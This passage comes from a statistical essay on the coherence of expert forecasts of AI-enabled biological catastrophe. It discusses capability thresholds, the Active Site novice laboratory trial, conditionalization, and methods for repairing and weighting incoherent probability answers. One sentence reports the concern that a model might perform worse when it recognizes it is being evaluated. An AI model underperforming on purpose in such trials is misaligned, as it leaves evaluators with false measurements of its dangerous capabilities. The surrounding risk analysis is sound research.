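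This assumes that the experts understood 0.3% as the overall risk, allowing for the possibility that AI would cross the threshold. The institute labels the figure "unconditionally" in one of its charts, which fits that reading. But it also calls the figure the "baseline", which a biologist could reasonably take to mean the current risk, before AI gains any of the abilities in the survey.

An expert who read the question that way gave P(U|not C) rather than P(U), so the 20% limit doesn't apply to her. If she put the chance of crossing at 11%, her P(U) would be 11% of 1.5% plus 89% of 0.3%, or about 0.43%. At a 50% chance, it would be 0.9%, three times the figure she wrote down. An analyst who took her 0.3% as P(U) might call her incoherent when she had answered a different question. Some experts may have read the question one way and some the other, in which case the median mixes two quantities.

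If the experts did mean 0.3% as P(U), the other scenarios add a constraint. Suppose an expert gives two capabilities a 15% chance each, and a 1.5% risk of an epidemic with either. Each forecast passes the test alone, because it only requires P(U) to be at least 0.225% (15% of 1.5%). But the two minimums add up to 0.45%, so they fit under 0.3% only if they overlap by at least 0.15 percentage points. That means at least two thirds of the epidemic risk with one capability must come from cases where AI also has the other. This is plausible for two tests of virology knowledge, and less so for abilities that AI might gain years apart.

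The same question of interpretation applies to the forecasts about safeguards. In the influenza scenario, the risk falls from 1.25% to 0.4% with the safeguards, about a threefold reduction. This comparison would understate their value if the 1.25% already allowed for the chance that they would be adopted. If an expert thought, when giving the 1.25%, that companies and governments had an even chance of adopting the measures anyway, her risk without them would be 2.1%, because the average of 2.1% and 0.4% is 1.25%. The measures would then cut the risk about fivefold.

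Even if the baseline were clearly defined, an analyst couldn't test the medians for coherence, because the median of coherent answers can be incoherent, as these three invented experts show.

| | Baseline P(U) | P(C) | P(U\|C) | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.3% | 10% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| Expert 2 | 0.2% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| Expert 3 | 2% | 40% | 4% | 1.6% |
| Median | 0.3% | 30% | 1.5% | 0.45% |

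Each expert's baseline is above their own floor, but the median baseline is below the floor calculated from the other two medians. Incoherent experts can also produce medians that look coherent. The survey's medians therefore can't establish whether the experts were coherent. Checking that requires each expert's own answers, including a probability for the early-2026 scenario.

### A trial with several possible results

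A later survey comes closer to an exact test. It accompanied a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial measured how many novices could complete three laboratory tasks relevant to building a virus, with the internet alone or with the internet and language models. In the survey, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists estimated the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also estimated what that risk would be if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models and got various results.

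The median risk was 0.3% if only 5% of the novices succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without, and 1.3% if half succeeded. Because these scenarios cover different levels of success, they give more information than a single threshold would. Regardless of the trial's outcome, the baseline risk has to equal the average of the risks given each possible result, weighted by the probability of that result.

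The forecasters mostly expected a result near the bottom of the scale. After seeing that 5.2% of novices with language models had succeeded in 2025, they gave a median forecast of 7% for 2026, and the middle half of their answers ran from 6% to 7.5%. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to a result like the lowest scenario, 8% to one like the middle scenario and 2% to one like the highest. If she uses the median risks, her baseline should be about 0.35%.

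The median baseline in the first survey was 0.3%, which is close enough to be coherent given the rounding. In the follow-up survey, after the forecasters learned the 2025 results, it was 0.2%, lower than the median risk in any of the three scenarios, including the one in which AI gives novices no help. A person whose baseline was below her forecast for every possible result would be incoherent, whatever probabilities she gave the results.

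The mismatch is suggestive but doesn't show that any forecaster made this error. The numbers are medians, the difference between 0.2% and 0.3% is small, and the conditional figures may belong with the earlier baseline. Forecasts also varied widely, with the middle half of the first survey's baselines running from 0.005% to 1%. Still, unpacking would produce this pattern. A question that describes a trial of novices building viruses may bring an outbreak to mind more vividly than a plain question about 2028, even when the trial's result is reassuring.

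### How people do on other subjects

Experts in other fields make the same kinds of error. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations that year. The typical answers were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The analysts gave the combination more than three times the probability, though it can't be more likely than the suspension alone because it includes the suspension.

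This is the closest parallel to a forecast of AI catastrophe, because the event was rare, nobody could calculate its probability, and the respondents were professional forecasters. But different people answered the two questions, as in the AI Impacts surveys, so the gap doesn't show that any one analyst was incoherent.

Unpacking also raises forecasts of terrorism. The psychologist David Mandel found in 2005 that people gave a higher risk of an attack when the question split attacks into different kinds. The same effect should appear in a survey that asks about AI catastrophe in general and then about engineered viruses, cyberattacks and rogue systems.

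Studies of conditional judgments are no more encouraging. Herbert Moskowitz and Rakesh Sarin reported in 1983 that people's conditional probabilities were often inconsistent with their other answers, and looked for aids to reduce the inconsistency, including a table of joint probabilities. In 2013 Christopher Wolfe, Christopher Fisher and Valerie Reyna asked people for P(A), P(B), P(A|B) and P(B|A). The four answers can be checked exactly for coherence, because P(A) × P(B|A) and P(B) × P(A|B) both equal the probability that A and B both happen.

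People did best when the two categories were identical, mutually exclusive or independent. They did worse when one category contained the other or the two partly overlapped, although diagrams and tables of frequencies helped. AI thresholds and catastrophes partly overlap, so they are one of the harder cases.

The same test would suit AI surveys. After an expert gives P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), researchers could ask her for the probability that AI had crossed the threshold, given that the catastrophe happens. Her first three answers already imply this probability, which is the share calculated earlier. For example, Kim's answers imply that a quarter of AI catastrophes would follow a self-replication finding by 2030. If Kim had said 80% when asked directly, at least one of the four numbers would have been wrong, even though the original three passed the floor test.

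### Random error and biased error

Some incoherence may come from people giving slightly different answers each time, with no consistent bias. McCaslin and colleagues have data on this, because most of the superforecasters had answered nearly all the same questions two months before the main survey. For events by 2030, the correlation between their earlier and later answers was 0.37 for P(C) and only 0.2 for the conditional forecasts. For events by 2050 or 2070, the figures were 0.5 and 0.92.

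The comparison exaggerates the noise somewhat, because people had about one minute per question the first time and 20 minutes the second, and the researchers had reworded a few questions. But the instability affected some of the study's most striking results. The superforecaster whose answers made the lockout look so important had treated it as far less informative in the first round. In that round, nobody thought fast growth in revenue from deep learning (the technique behind current AI) would be at all informative about extinction, but in the main survey it was the second most informative of the events by 2030, based on the superforecasters' average scores.

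Such noise can make a coherent person fail. Suppose an expert's considered opinions are 0.3% for the baseline, 15% for P(C) and 1.5% for P(U|C), so her floor is 0.225%. If each answer has a random error, usually less than a factor of 1.5 in either direction, she will fail the floor test about a third of the time. With errors of the same size, Ash, whose share is only 10%, would fail about one time in 2,000. A low failure rate may therefore mean only that most forecasters were far from the limit.

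Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed in 2014 that noise explains many classic errors in probability judgment. In their model, a person estimates a probability by recalling examples and counting them, with a small chance, *d*, of misreading each one. If the true proportion is *p*, the person's estimates average (1 − 2*d*) × *p* + *d*, which is closer to 50% than *p* is.

The errors in this model cancel in certain combinations of answers. If A has a 30% chance, B has 40%, both together have 10%, and at least one has 60%, then with *d* at 10% the estimates average 34%, 42%, 18% and 58%. Every estimate is off, but the first two still add up to the same total as the last two, as probability theory requires. Costello and Watts found that people's answers, when combined this way, were close to the theory on average, even though many individuals rated "A and B" as more likely than A.

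If people judge conditional probabilities by the same noisy counting, their answers also obey the law of total probability on average. But coherent forecasts can still understate how much crossing a threshold raises the risk. Suppose the true relative risk is 5, as before, and the same expert misreads one example in a hundred. Her baseline forecast will average about 1.3% and her conditional forecast about 2.4%, which implies that crossing the threshold less than doubles the risk.

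It isn't clear that the model applies to AI catastrophes, since nobody has any examples to recall. But it suggests a way to tell random error from bias in a survey that asks for all four probabilities. If the errors are random, people's baselines should fall above and below the figure required by the law of total probability about equally often. If vivid scenarios inflate the conditional forecasts, most baselines will fall below that figure. The surveys described here have published too few of these answers to make the comparison. The missing one is usually P(U|not C), which a survey could get by asking each expert one more question.

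## Whether experts move when a threshold is crossed

The tests so far compare forecasts that a person holds at about the same time, but a tripwire also depends on whether experts change their forecasts when the threshold is crossed. When a developer reads that the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched a team of virologists, it assumes that the experts will put the risk at 1.5% once AI does match them. If they keep forecasting 0.3%, either the developer has planned for a danger that the experts don't believe in, or the experts have failed to notice that the danger has arrived.

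### The rule for learning

Imagine 1,000 possible futures again. AI crosses the threshold in 200 of them, and 3 of those 200 contain an epidemic. An expert who learns that AI has crossed the threshold, and learns nothing else, can rule out the other 800 futures. She has no reason to see the remaining 200 differently, so her new baseline should be 3 in 200, or 1.5%, which was already her conditional forecast:

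New P(U) after learning C = old P(U|C)

Philosophers call this rule conditionalization. It doesn't follow from the law of total probability, which only connects forecasts held at the same time. An expert could pass every test in the last two sections on Monday, learn C on Tuesday, and pass them all again on Wednesday with a baseline of 0.3%.

The philosopher David Lewis devised a betting argument for the rule, and Paul Teller published the argument in 1973. Suppose the expert gives C a 20% chance and U a 1.5% chance given C, but a bookmaker knows that she will put the chance of U at 0.3% if she learns C. For $15, he sells her a ticket that pays $1,000 if C and U both happen and is refunded if C doesn't happen. For $2.40, he sells her another that pays $12 if C happens. Both prices are fair by her probabilities. If C doesn't happen, she gets the $15 back and loses $2.40. If C happens, she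 collects $12 on the second ticket and sells the first back to him for $3, which she now considers fair. She has paid $17.40 and received $15, so she again loses $2.40.

This argument is weaker than the one about forecasts held at one time, because the bookmaker has to know in advance how the forecaster will change her mind. David Christensen objected in 1991 that a bookmaker could profit in much the same way from a husband and wife who disagree, even though neither need be irrational. Perhaps a person can also rationally disagree with her earlier self. But a developer with a tripwire uses a forecaster's earlier forecast to decide what to do later, so it needs to know whether her earlier and later forecasts agree.

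The rule also explains the earlier limit on how an expert can expect her forecast to change. The average of her possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, has to equal today's forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a skeptic at 1% who considers a question with a 20% chance of resolving "yes". A "yes" would move the skeptic to 3.37% and a "no" to 0.41%, and the weighted average is 1%. The skeptic's forecast is certain to change, but the skeptic can't expect it to rise or fall on average.

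The skeptic mentioned earlier noticed a conflict with this rule and raised a forecast from one in 100 million to one in 10 million, but that may still have been too low. This person saw about an even chance of a rise, so if a typical rise would have been to one in a million, the forecast should already have been at least one in 2 million, fifty times the original figure.

Forecasts should also fall when AI doesn't cross a threshold by a deadline. The concerned group in the 2023 study would be less worried if 2030 arrived without a finding that AI can self-replicate, because AI would have improved for years without showing the necessary abilities. If an expert raises her forecast at every crossing but never lowers it when a deadline passes without one, her forecast will drift upward in a way she could have predicted.

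News should change a forecast only to the extent that it is surprising. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the study and none raised them. Three of the six cited the response of governments and the public after the release of GPT-4, and one of these said it had "exceeded my (fairly high) expectations". That surprise is a good reason to lower a forecast, since a response the participant already expected should have been part of the original 25%. Because half of the six were reacting to the same events, the absence of any increases is less suspicious than it would be if each person had reacted to separate news.

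### After o3 matched the virologists

The virology threshold provides a natural test because OpenAI's o3 crossed it by April 2025, years earlier than most experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity survey had expected. Those experts had forecast that crossing it would raise the risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. According to METR (2026), o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

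From about August 2025, Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people forecasting the result of Active Site's laboratory trial. The median respondent still put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, and three quarters put it at 1% or less, so most were well below the 1.5% that the rule seems to require.

The apparent failure to move may not be real, because the two surveys had different panels. The second panel consisted of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Its larger share of superforecasters probably doesn't explain the result, since superforecasters in the earlier survey answered much as the experts did. But the new panel might have said 0.1% if asked before April, which would mean its forecast had tripled. Some panelists may also not have heard about o3, so they couldn't have taken it into account.

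The two surveys also defined the harm slightly differently. The later one counted any human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, while the earlier one counted only deaths. The broader definition should have raised the forecast, which makes the unchanged 0.3% a little more puzzling.

The earlier experts had to suppose that the evaluation took place in the first quarter of 2026, but this date explains less than it might seem to. Although nobody could know the result in August 2025, a model that had passed in April was very likely to pass again, and newer models were likely to do better.

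New safeguards are a more promising explanation. In the earlier survey's influenza scenario, jailbreak protections and compulsory DNA screening cut the median risk by about two thirds. The same proportional cut would lower 1.5% to 0.48%, which isn't far from 0.3% given how widely forecasts vary. But AI developers can introduce only some of these safeguards themselves, and a conditional forecast should already have accounted for any safeguards the experts expected after the threshold was crossed.

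Respondents' other forecasts count against another possible explanation, that they thought a high score on a virology test wouldn't translate into useful help in a laboratory. Before they knew the result of the trial, their median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with AI as well. If they expected AI to more than double novices' success, they couldn't easily dismiss o3's score as irrelevant to laboratory work.

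The comparison gives a developer reason to doubt that 1.5% predicts what experts will believe after a crossing. It can't show that any individual broke the rule, because that would require questioning the same people before and after the news.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that provided new evidence for studying whether experts change their forecasts. Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with their safety classifiers turned off.

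For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They received objectives but had to work out which methods and materials to use. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

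Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, though a difference that large could have been luck. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Both groups, however, rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

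The forecasters had expected far more people to succeed with AI. If the true success rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The result without AI was less surprising, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

The trial is much less informative about how many times AI multiplies a novice's chance of success. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The forecasters' medians imply a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the interval. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but there were so few successes that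 the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

They therefore combined all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model, which put the ratio for the core sequence at 1.32. The virologists had forecast 30% without AI and 40% with it, a ratio of 1.33. Of all the groups, they came closest to the model's estimate of how much AI would help, though they were the least accurate on how many novices would succeed. The superforecasters' forecasts of 8% and 16% were much closer to the actual success rates, but they expected AI to double the rate.

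A sensible forecaster would therefore conclude that novices find this work harder than expected, and that mid-2025 AI is unlikely to have a very large effect. She shouldn't conclude that AI gave no help.

### How the forecasters responded

Three months after their first answers, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Their median forecast of the risk of an outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Six of them lowered their forecast, eight left it unchanged and one raised it.

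We can judge whether the experts moved by the right amount by comparing their new forecast with what they had said they would forecast. For an imagined repeat of the trial in 2026, their median risk forecast was 0.3% if only 5% of novices succeeded and 0.7% if AI raised success from 5% to 25%. The actual success rate was 5.2%, so their new baseline of 0.2% should be compared with the 0.3% forecast.

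That is close, but the test was easy to pass because the conditional forecast for a 5% result was the same as the original baseline. Forecasters who followed the rule and forecasters who ignored the trial would both have stayed at 0.3%. A 25% result would have distinguished the two groups, because the rule would then have required the median forecaster to more than double her forecast.

The dates also don't match. If only 5% of novices succeeded with 2026 models, that would be more reassuring than the same result with 2025 models, because it would mean another year of progress had made no difference. The matching forecast for the actual trial should therefore be 0.3% or slightly higher, so 0.2% looks like a small overreaction. The gap could equally come from rounding or from comparing medians of different people. The forecasters had also seen each other's answers by then, so some of the change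 may be a response to those answers rather than to the trial.

The original 0.3% is harder to explain. Parry and colleagues don't say whether the medians for the imagined results come from the first or the second round. If they come from the first, the forecasters expected about 27% of novices to succeed with AI and said a result of 25% would put the risk at 0.7%, so their baseline should have been nearer 0.7% than 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because they also expected more novices to succeed without AI than in the imagined result. But it suggests that they made little use of their beliefs about AI and novices when they forecast the risk.

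The small change after the trial may still have been right, because the survey counted accidental releases as well as deliberate ones, and the risk of a leak from a professional laboratory doesn't depend on what novices can learn from AI. Suppose professionals and governments accounted for two thirds of a forecaster's 0.3%. If she halved the rest after the trial, her forecast would fall only to 0.25%. Parry and colleagues found that forecasts of novices' ability to build a virus fell much more than forecasts of an outbreak, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

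### Supposing and learning

Psychologists have tested the rule on simpler questions. In *Updating: Learning versus supposing* (2012), Jiaying Zhao and colleagues compared the probability people gave an event when they supposed something else was true with the probability people gave after learning it was true. The two should be equal, but in three experiments supposing changed the probability less than learning did.

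If AI experts react the same way, their conditional forecasts understate how worried they will be after a crossing, and a developer that relies on those forecasts will set its tripwires too late. The small overreaction to the laboratory trial would fit this pattern, but the virology threshold doesn't. One panel's median forecast rose fivefold when its members supposed that AI had matched the virologists, yet after AI had done so, another panel's median was no higher than the first panel's starting point.

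The setting may explain the difference. Participants in an experiment learn a fact and are then asked what follows from it. But o3's score was one news item among many, and forecasters had to remember it and connect it to epidemic risk unprompted. A conditional question makes that connection for them, and its vivid description of what AI can do may inflate their answers through unpacking.

These effects push in opposite directions, so a developer can't correct for them by multiplying every conditional forecast by a fixed number. It could reduce the second effect by asking the original experts for a new baseline soon after a threshold is crossed, in a question that reminds them of the test result. Their answers would still differ from what they would have thought without the reminder, but a developer mostly needs their considered opinion.

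### When staying put is reasonable

The rule applies to someone who learns only C, but people always learn other things too. Suppose an expert's 1.5% was a weighted average of two possibilities. She thought that if AI matched the virologists, there was a 20% chance that it would also be a good laboratory teacher, with a 6% risk of an epidemic, and an 80% chance that it wouldn't, with a 0.375% risk. If she learns that AI has passed the test and is a poor teacher, her forecast should be 0.375%, which is consistent with the rule even though it is barely above her baseline of 0.3%.

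By early 2026 there was good evidence for a gap of this kind. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The benefit in Active Site's laboratory was far smaller. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the same pattern across several kinds of evaluation: AI helps a lot with biological information, and tests of that help have reached their ceiling, but its help with carrying out the whole process is small and uncertain.

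Experts should probably respond more when AI crosses a threshold defined by a trial than when it crosses one defined by a test. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates how crossing a trial-based threshold would change the annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. The threshold is crossed if a trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza, and experts judge that AI can help produce a satisfactory plan for an attack. Righetti's model multiplies the number of people who could make a virus by the chances that they would try, avoid being stopped and start an epidemic. In the model, crossing the threshold raises the annual risk from 0.15% to 1.0%. Eleven reviewers gave similar median estimates, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

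AI had not crossed that threshold in Active Site's trial. Success was slightly lower with AI, even though the virus was easier to make than influenza, and the trial would almost certainly have detected a true gain of ten percentage points. A forecaster who accepted Righetti's model could therefore learn of o3's score and the trial's result and stay near her old baseline. She could also say which of the model's numbers the news had changed, so that others could check her reasoning.

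An expert who expected the crossing also has little reason to change her forecast when it happens. If she gave C a 90% chance, with a risk of 1.5% if it happened and 0.3% if it didn't, her baseline was already 1.38% and should rise only to 1.5%. This reasoning applies to few of the experts in the biosecurity survey, because most of them expected the crossing years later.

The four months without an epidemic since the threshold was crossed are a poor reason to keep the lower forecast. The chance of four months without one is 99.5% if the annual risk is 1.5%, and 99.9% if it is 0.3%. That difference is too small to show which forecast is better, and the experts were forecasting risk in 2028 anyway.

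The 30 forecasters who left their forecasts unchanged after the trial have a reasonable case, since the arguments for caution apply to good news as well. One of the trial's researchers notes in METR's post that the trial tested only whether AI helps novices, not teams of experts. The trial may also have underestimated what novices could do with more practice, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adds that a model might perform worse when it recognizes it is in such a trial.

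An expert can also decide that her original conditional forecast was a mistake. She may have given 1.5% after a minute's thought and see, once the threshold is crossed, that the test never measured what worried her. It would be silly to hold her to that forecast. But anyone who finds the update inconvenient can give the same excuse, and a threshold is of little use as a warning if experts can always revise their conditional forecasts after it is crossed.

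A survey can make that excuse harder to abuse by asking an extra question at the start: "If AI crosses this threshold and you don't raise your forecast, what is the most likely reason?" An expert who wrote "because a trial found that novices still can't do the work" can later cite Active Site's result, while one who wrote "because developers have added strong safeguards" would have to show that developers had added them.

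## Repairing incoherent answers and combining experts

When an expert's answers fail a coherence test, at least one of them is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2%, the chance that AI crosses a threshold at 40%, and the chance of a catastrophe if AI crosses it at 10%. Across 1,000 possible futures, her answers imply 40 catastrophes after a crossing but only 20 in total. A developer can't plan for both numbers, so someone has to change at least one of the three answers.

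The expert is the obvious person to repair her own answers. An analyst can show her the 40 and the 20 and ask her to reconsider, as the Forecasting Research Institute's survey software did. She may realize that she gave 2% as the risk from today's AI, which no formula could have revealed. But she may also make the quickest edit that passes the test, such as raising 2% to 4%. Her baseline would then equal the floor, which implies that catastrophe is impossible unless AI crosses the threshold. She may also be unavailable once the survey is over.

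### Moving to the nearest coherent answers

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, compared repairing incoherent probabilities to surveying. A surveyor's measured angles and distances contain small errors and rarely fit together as geometry requires, so the surveyor adjusts them until they do. One of the paper's two approaches similarly assumes that a person has coherent opinions but distorts them slightly when stating them. The analyst looks for the coherent numbers closest to the stated ones, usually by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared changes.

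Let u, c and r be the repaired values of P(U), P(C) and P(U|C). The analyst minimizes

(u − 0.02)² + (c − 0.40)² + (r − 0.10)²

while requiring u to be at least c × r. The solution is 3.7%, 39.8% and 9.3%. The baseline nearly doubles and the other two answers barely move, because raising the baseline is the cheapest way to close the gap. One point added to the baseline closes a full point, while one point off the conditional forecast closes only 0.4 points, and one point off P(C) closes only 0.1.

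The result changes if the analyst measures changes as proportions, by taking logarithms before squaring. The floor is twice the baseline, and this method splits that factor of 2 equally among the three answers. Each changes by a factor of the cube root of 2, or 1.26, so the baseline rises to 2.5% and the others fall to 31.7% and 7.9%. A third option is to use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.

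| Scale for measuring changes | P(U) | P(C) | P(U\|C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 2% | 40% | 10% |
| Percentage points | 3.7% | 39.8% | 9.3% |
| Log-odds | 2.7% | 35.2% | 7.7% |
| Logarithms | 2.5% | 31.7% | 7.9% |

The right scale for adjusting answers depends on the errors people make. Percentage points suit someone who is as likely to be five points off when she answers 2% as when she answers 40%. That is hard to believe about rare harms, where an expert is more likely to be wrong by a factor of two or three. Lindley and colleagues also think errors of constant size are more plausible in log-odds than in percentage points. They asked one person for the chances of dying from each of five causes that together covered every death, and the answers added up to only 83%, perhaps because the topic was unpleasant. Least squares on percentage points added 3.4 points to every cause,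 while least squares on log-odds added between 1 and 6 points.

How sure the expert is of each answer can matter even more than the scale. Lindley and colleagues suggest asking for a range around each number and adjusting the answers with the widest ranges most. Suppose the analyst uses logarithms and the expert's typical error is three times as large for the baseline as for the other two answers. The repaired baseline is then 3.5%. If the conditional forecast has the larger error instead, the baseline is 2.1% and the conditional forecast falls to 5.7%. The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1954 that probability theory offers no rule for choosing which opinions to revise, although people naturally give up the ones they are less sure of.

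Like the expert's quick edit, every repair in the table implies that catastrophe can't happen without a crossing, because the nearest coherent answers lie exactly on the floor. Asking the expert for P(U|not C), the probability of catastrophe without a crossing, helps only if the repair measures changes on a suitable scale. If the expert answers 0.5%, least squares on logarithms leaves that answer almost unchanged and gives a baseline of 2.7%. Least squares on percentage points cuts the 0.5% to zero, because half a point is a trivial change on that scale.

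The nearest coherent answers are not always more accurate, either. The theorem in the first section guarantees that some coherent set of answers scores better than the original however events turn out, and for plain events the nearest set does. This doesn't always hold for the nearest set when the answers include a conditional forecast, because a conditional forecast is the ratio of two probabilities, which changes the shape of the set of coherent answers. If AI crosses the threshold and no catastrophe follows, the percentage-point repair has a total squared penalty of 0.3720, slightly higher than the original answers' 0.3704.

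An analyst can recover the guarantee by repairing the unconditional probabilities instead. The expert's answers give "C and U" 4%, U 2% and C 40%. The nearest coherent set gives 3%, 3% and 40%, so the conditional forecast becomes 7.5%. Whatever happens, this set has a lower penalty than the original answers for those three events. But it still gives catastrophe without C a probability of zero, so it may describe her opinion poorly despite the guarantee.

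The other approach that Lindley and colleagues describe treats the expert's answers as evidence. In their example, a forecaster gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 30% chance. Repairing the mismatch as a slip raises the chance of rain to 65%. But an investigator who knows the forecaster's habits might conclude that such answers are much more common before wet days than dry ones, and the investigator's own probability of rain in the example is 77%. This approach makes better use of the answers if the forecaster has a long record, but nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes.

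### Whether repair makes forecasts more accurate

Analysts can also use incoherence to decide how much each person's answers should count. In 2013 Christopher Karvetski and colleagues tested this in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*. They asked for extra, logically related probabilities, repaired each person's answers, and gave more weight to people whose answers needed less repair. Across two studies, this method improved on a simple average of the forecasts by up to 30%.

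*The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) reanalyzed data from two kinds of task. In one, 58 psychology students gave probabilities for related statements on 60 topics, such as that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. In the other, 2,858 people estimated how common certain genes were in two species of turtle on an imaginary island, and were given enough information to calculate every answer.

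In both cases the researchers repaired everyone's answers first, so the comparison shows what weighting adds to repair. Weighting by coherence cut the average error by up to 21.4% on the general-knowledge questions and up to 38.0% on the turtle questions. These are the best results from many combinations of weighting formula, weighting strength and group size, so an analyst choosing a formula in advance should expect a smaller reduction.

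Collins and colleagues offer a different explanation for each task. On the turtle questions, the rules of probability produced the right answers, so people who followed them were both coherent and accurate. On the moon question, a student who knew the answer would give 100%, 0% and 100%, which is coherent even if the student had never thought about probability. Weighting worked best when related statements were far apart, because students who didn't know the answer were then less likely to be coherent by accident.

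Neither explanation applies well to AI catastrophes. An expert can't calculate the answer from information in the survey, and nobody knows it the way some students know who first walked on the moon. Coherence might still be a sign of careful thought. Collins and colleagues cite evidence that superforecasters are more coherent than other forecasters. They also criticize the older experiments described in the first section, which found no relation between coherence and accuracy. Those experiments were small, and their measure of coherence let opposite errors cancel out. But people's coherence on *other* general-knowledge questions did little to predict their accuracy, so a developer shouldn't expect coherence on practice questions to identify the best forecasters of catastrophe.

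Weighting people by coherence can also give too much influence to the wrong ones. Four participants in the turtle study answered 50% to everything. Their answers were perfectly coherent but off by about 25 points on average, and strong weighting gave them great influence. Similarly, an expert in a threshold survey could repeat her baseline as her conditional forecast. She would pass every coherence test and get full weight, while a colleague who thought hard about the threshold but made a mistake that broke coherence would lose some.

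The usual measure of incoherence, the distance in percentage points between a person's original and repaired answers, is also poorly suited to small probabilities. The expert with a 2% baseline and a 4% floor has a distance of 1.9 points. Someone with a 30% baseline who gave 60% for each of the other answers has a floor of 36% and a distance of 4.6 points. One of the formulas that Collins and colleagues tested would give the first person a weight of 0.83 and the second 0.63, even though the first person's floor is twice her baseline and the second's is only 1.2 times the baseline.

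Their measure of accuracy would also mislead anyone forecasting a rare harm. They used the plain gap between a forecast and the truth, which isn't a proper score, so someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 1% chance does best by answering zero. (The 2013 study used the Brier score, which doesn't have this problem.)

Fan and colleagues (2019) combined repair and weighting with a different kind of question in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*. They built on evidence that people do better when an analyst derives probabilities from their relative judgments. In a threshold survey, an interviewer could ask how many times a crossing would multiply the risk. The expert at the start of this section would have to answer "five times". Since she gives the crossing a 40% chance, a coherent answer can be at most 2.5 times, and the interviewer could point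 that out at once.

### Coherent experts with incoherent medians

An analyst can repair each expert's answers and still get an incoherent forecast by combining them badly. The medians of coherent answers can fail the floor test, as an earlier example showed, and they can fail it by a wide margin, as with these three invented experts.

| | P(C) | P(U\|C) | P(U) | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
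| Expert 2 | 10% | 50% | 6% | 5% |
| Expert 3 | 50% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 6% | 25% |

Each of the three experts is coherent, but their median baseline is less than a quarter of the floor set by the medians of P(C) and P(U|C). Those two medians combine the view that a crossing is likely with the view that it would be very dangerous. Only Expert 3 holds both views, and the median baseline is not affected by how high Expert 3's baseline is.

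Averaging each answer separately can also produce an incoherent set, even when every expert is coherent. Suppose one expert gives 90% for P(C), 1% for P(U|C) and 1% for the baseline, and another gives 1%, 90% and 1%. Both are coherent, because their baselines are above the floor of P(C) × P(U|C), which is 0.9% for each. Their averages are 45.5%, 45.5% and 1%, which are incoherent because the floor is now 20.7% and the baseline is still 1%.

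The three experts in the table happen to avoid such an obvious failure. Their averages are 36.7%, 34% and a baseline of 12.7%, which is just above the floor of 12.5%. But those averages imply a P(U|not C) of only 0.3%, while each expert's own answers imply at least 1.1%. If the analyst also averages the three implied values of P(U|not C), the result is 4.4%, and the law of total probability then requires a baseline of 15.2%, not 12.7%.

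The solution is to average the probabilities of complete outcomes. Each expert's answers divide 1,000 futures into four kinds, as in the joint distributions described earlier.

| | C and U | C without U | U without C | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 10 | 490 | 10 | 490 |
| Expert 2 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 890 |
| Expert 3 | 250 | 250 | 50 | 450 |
| Average | 103 | 263 | 23 | 610 |

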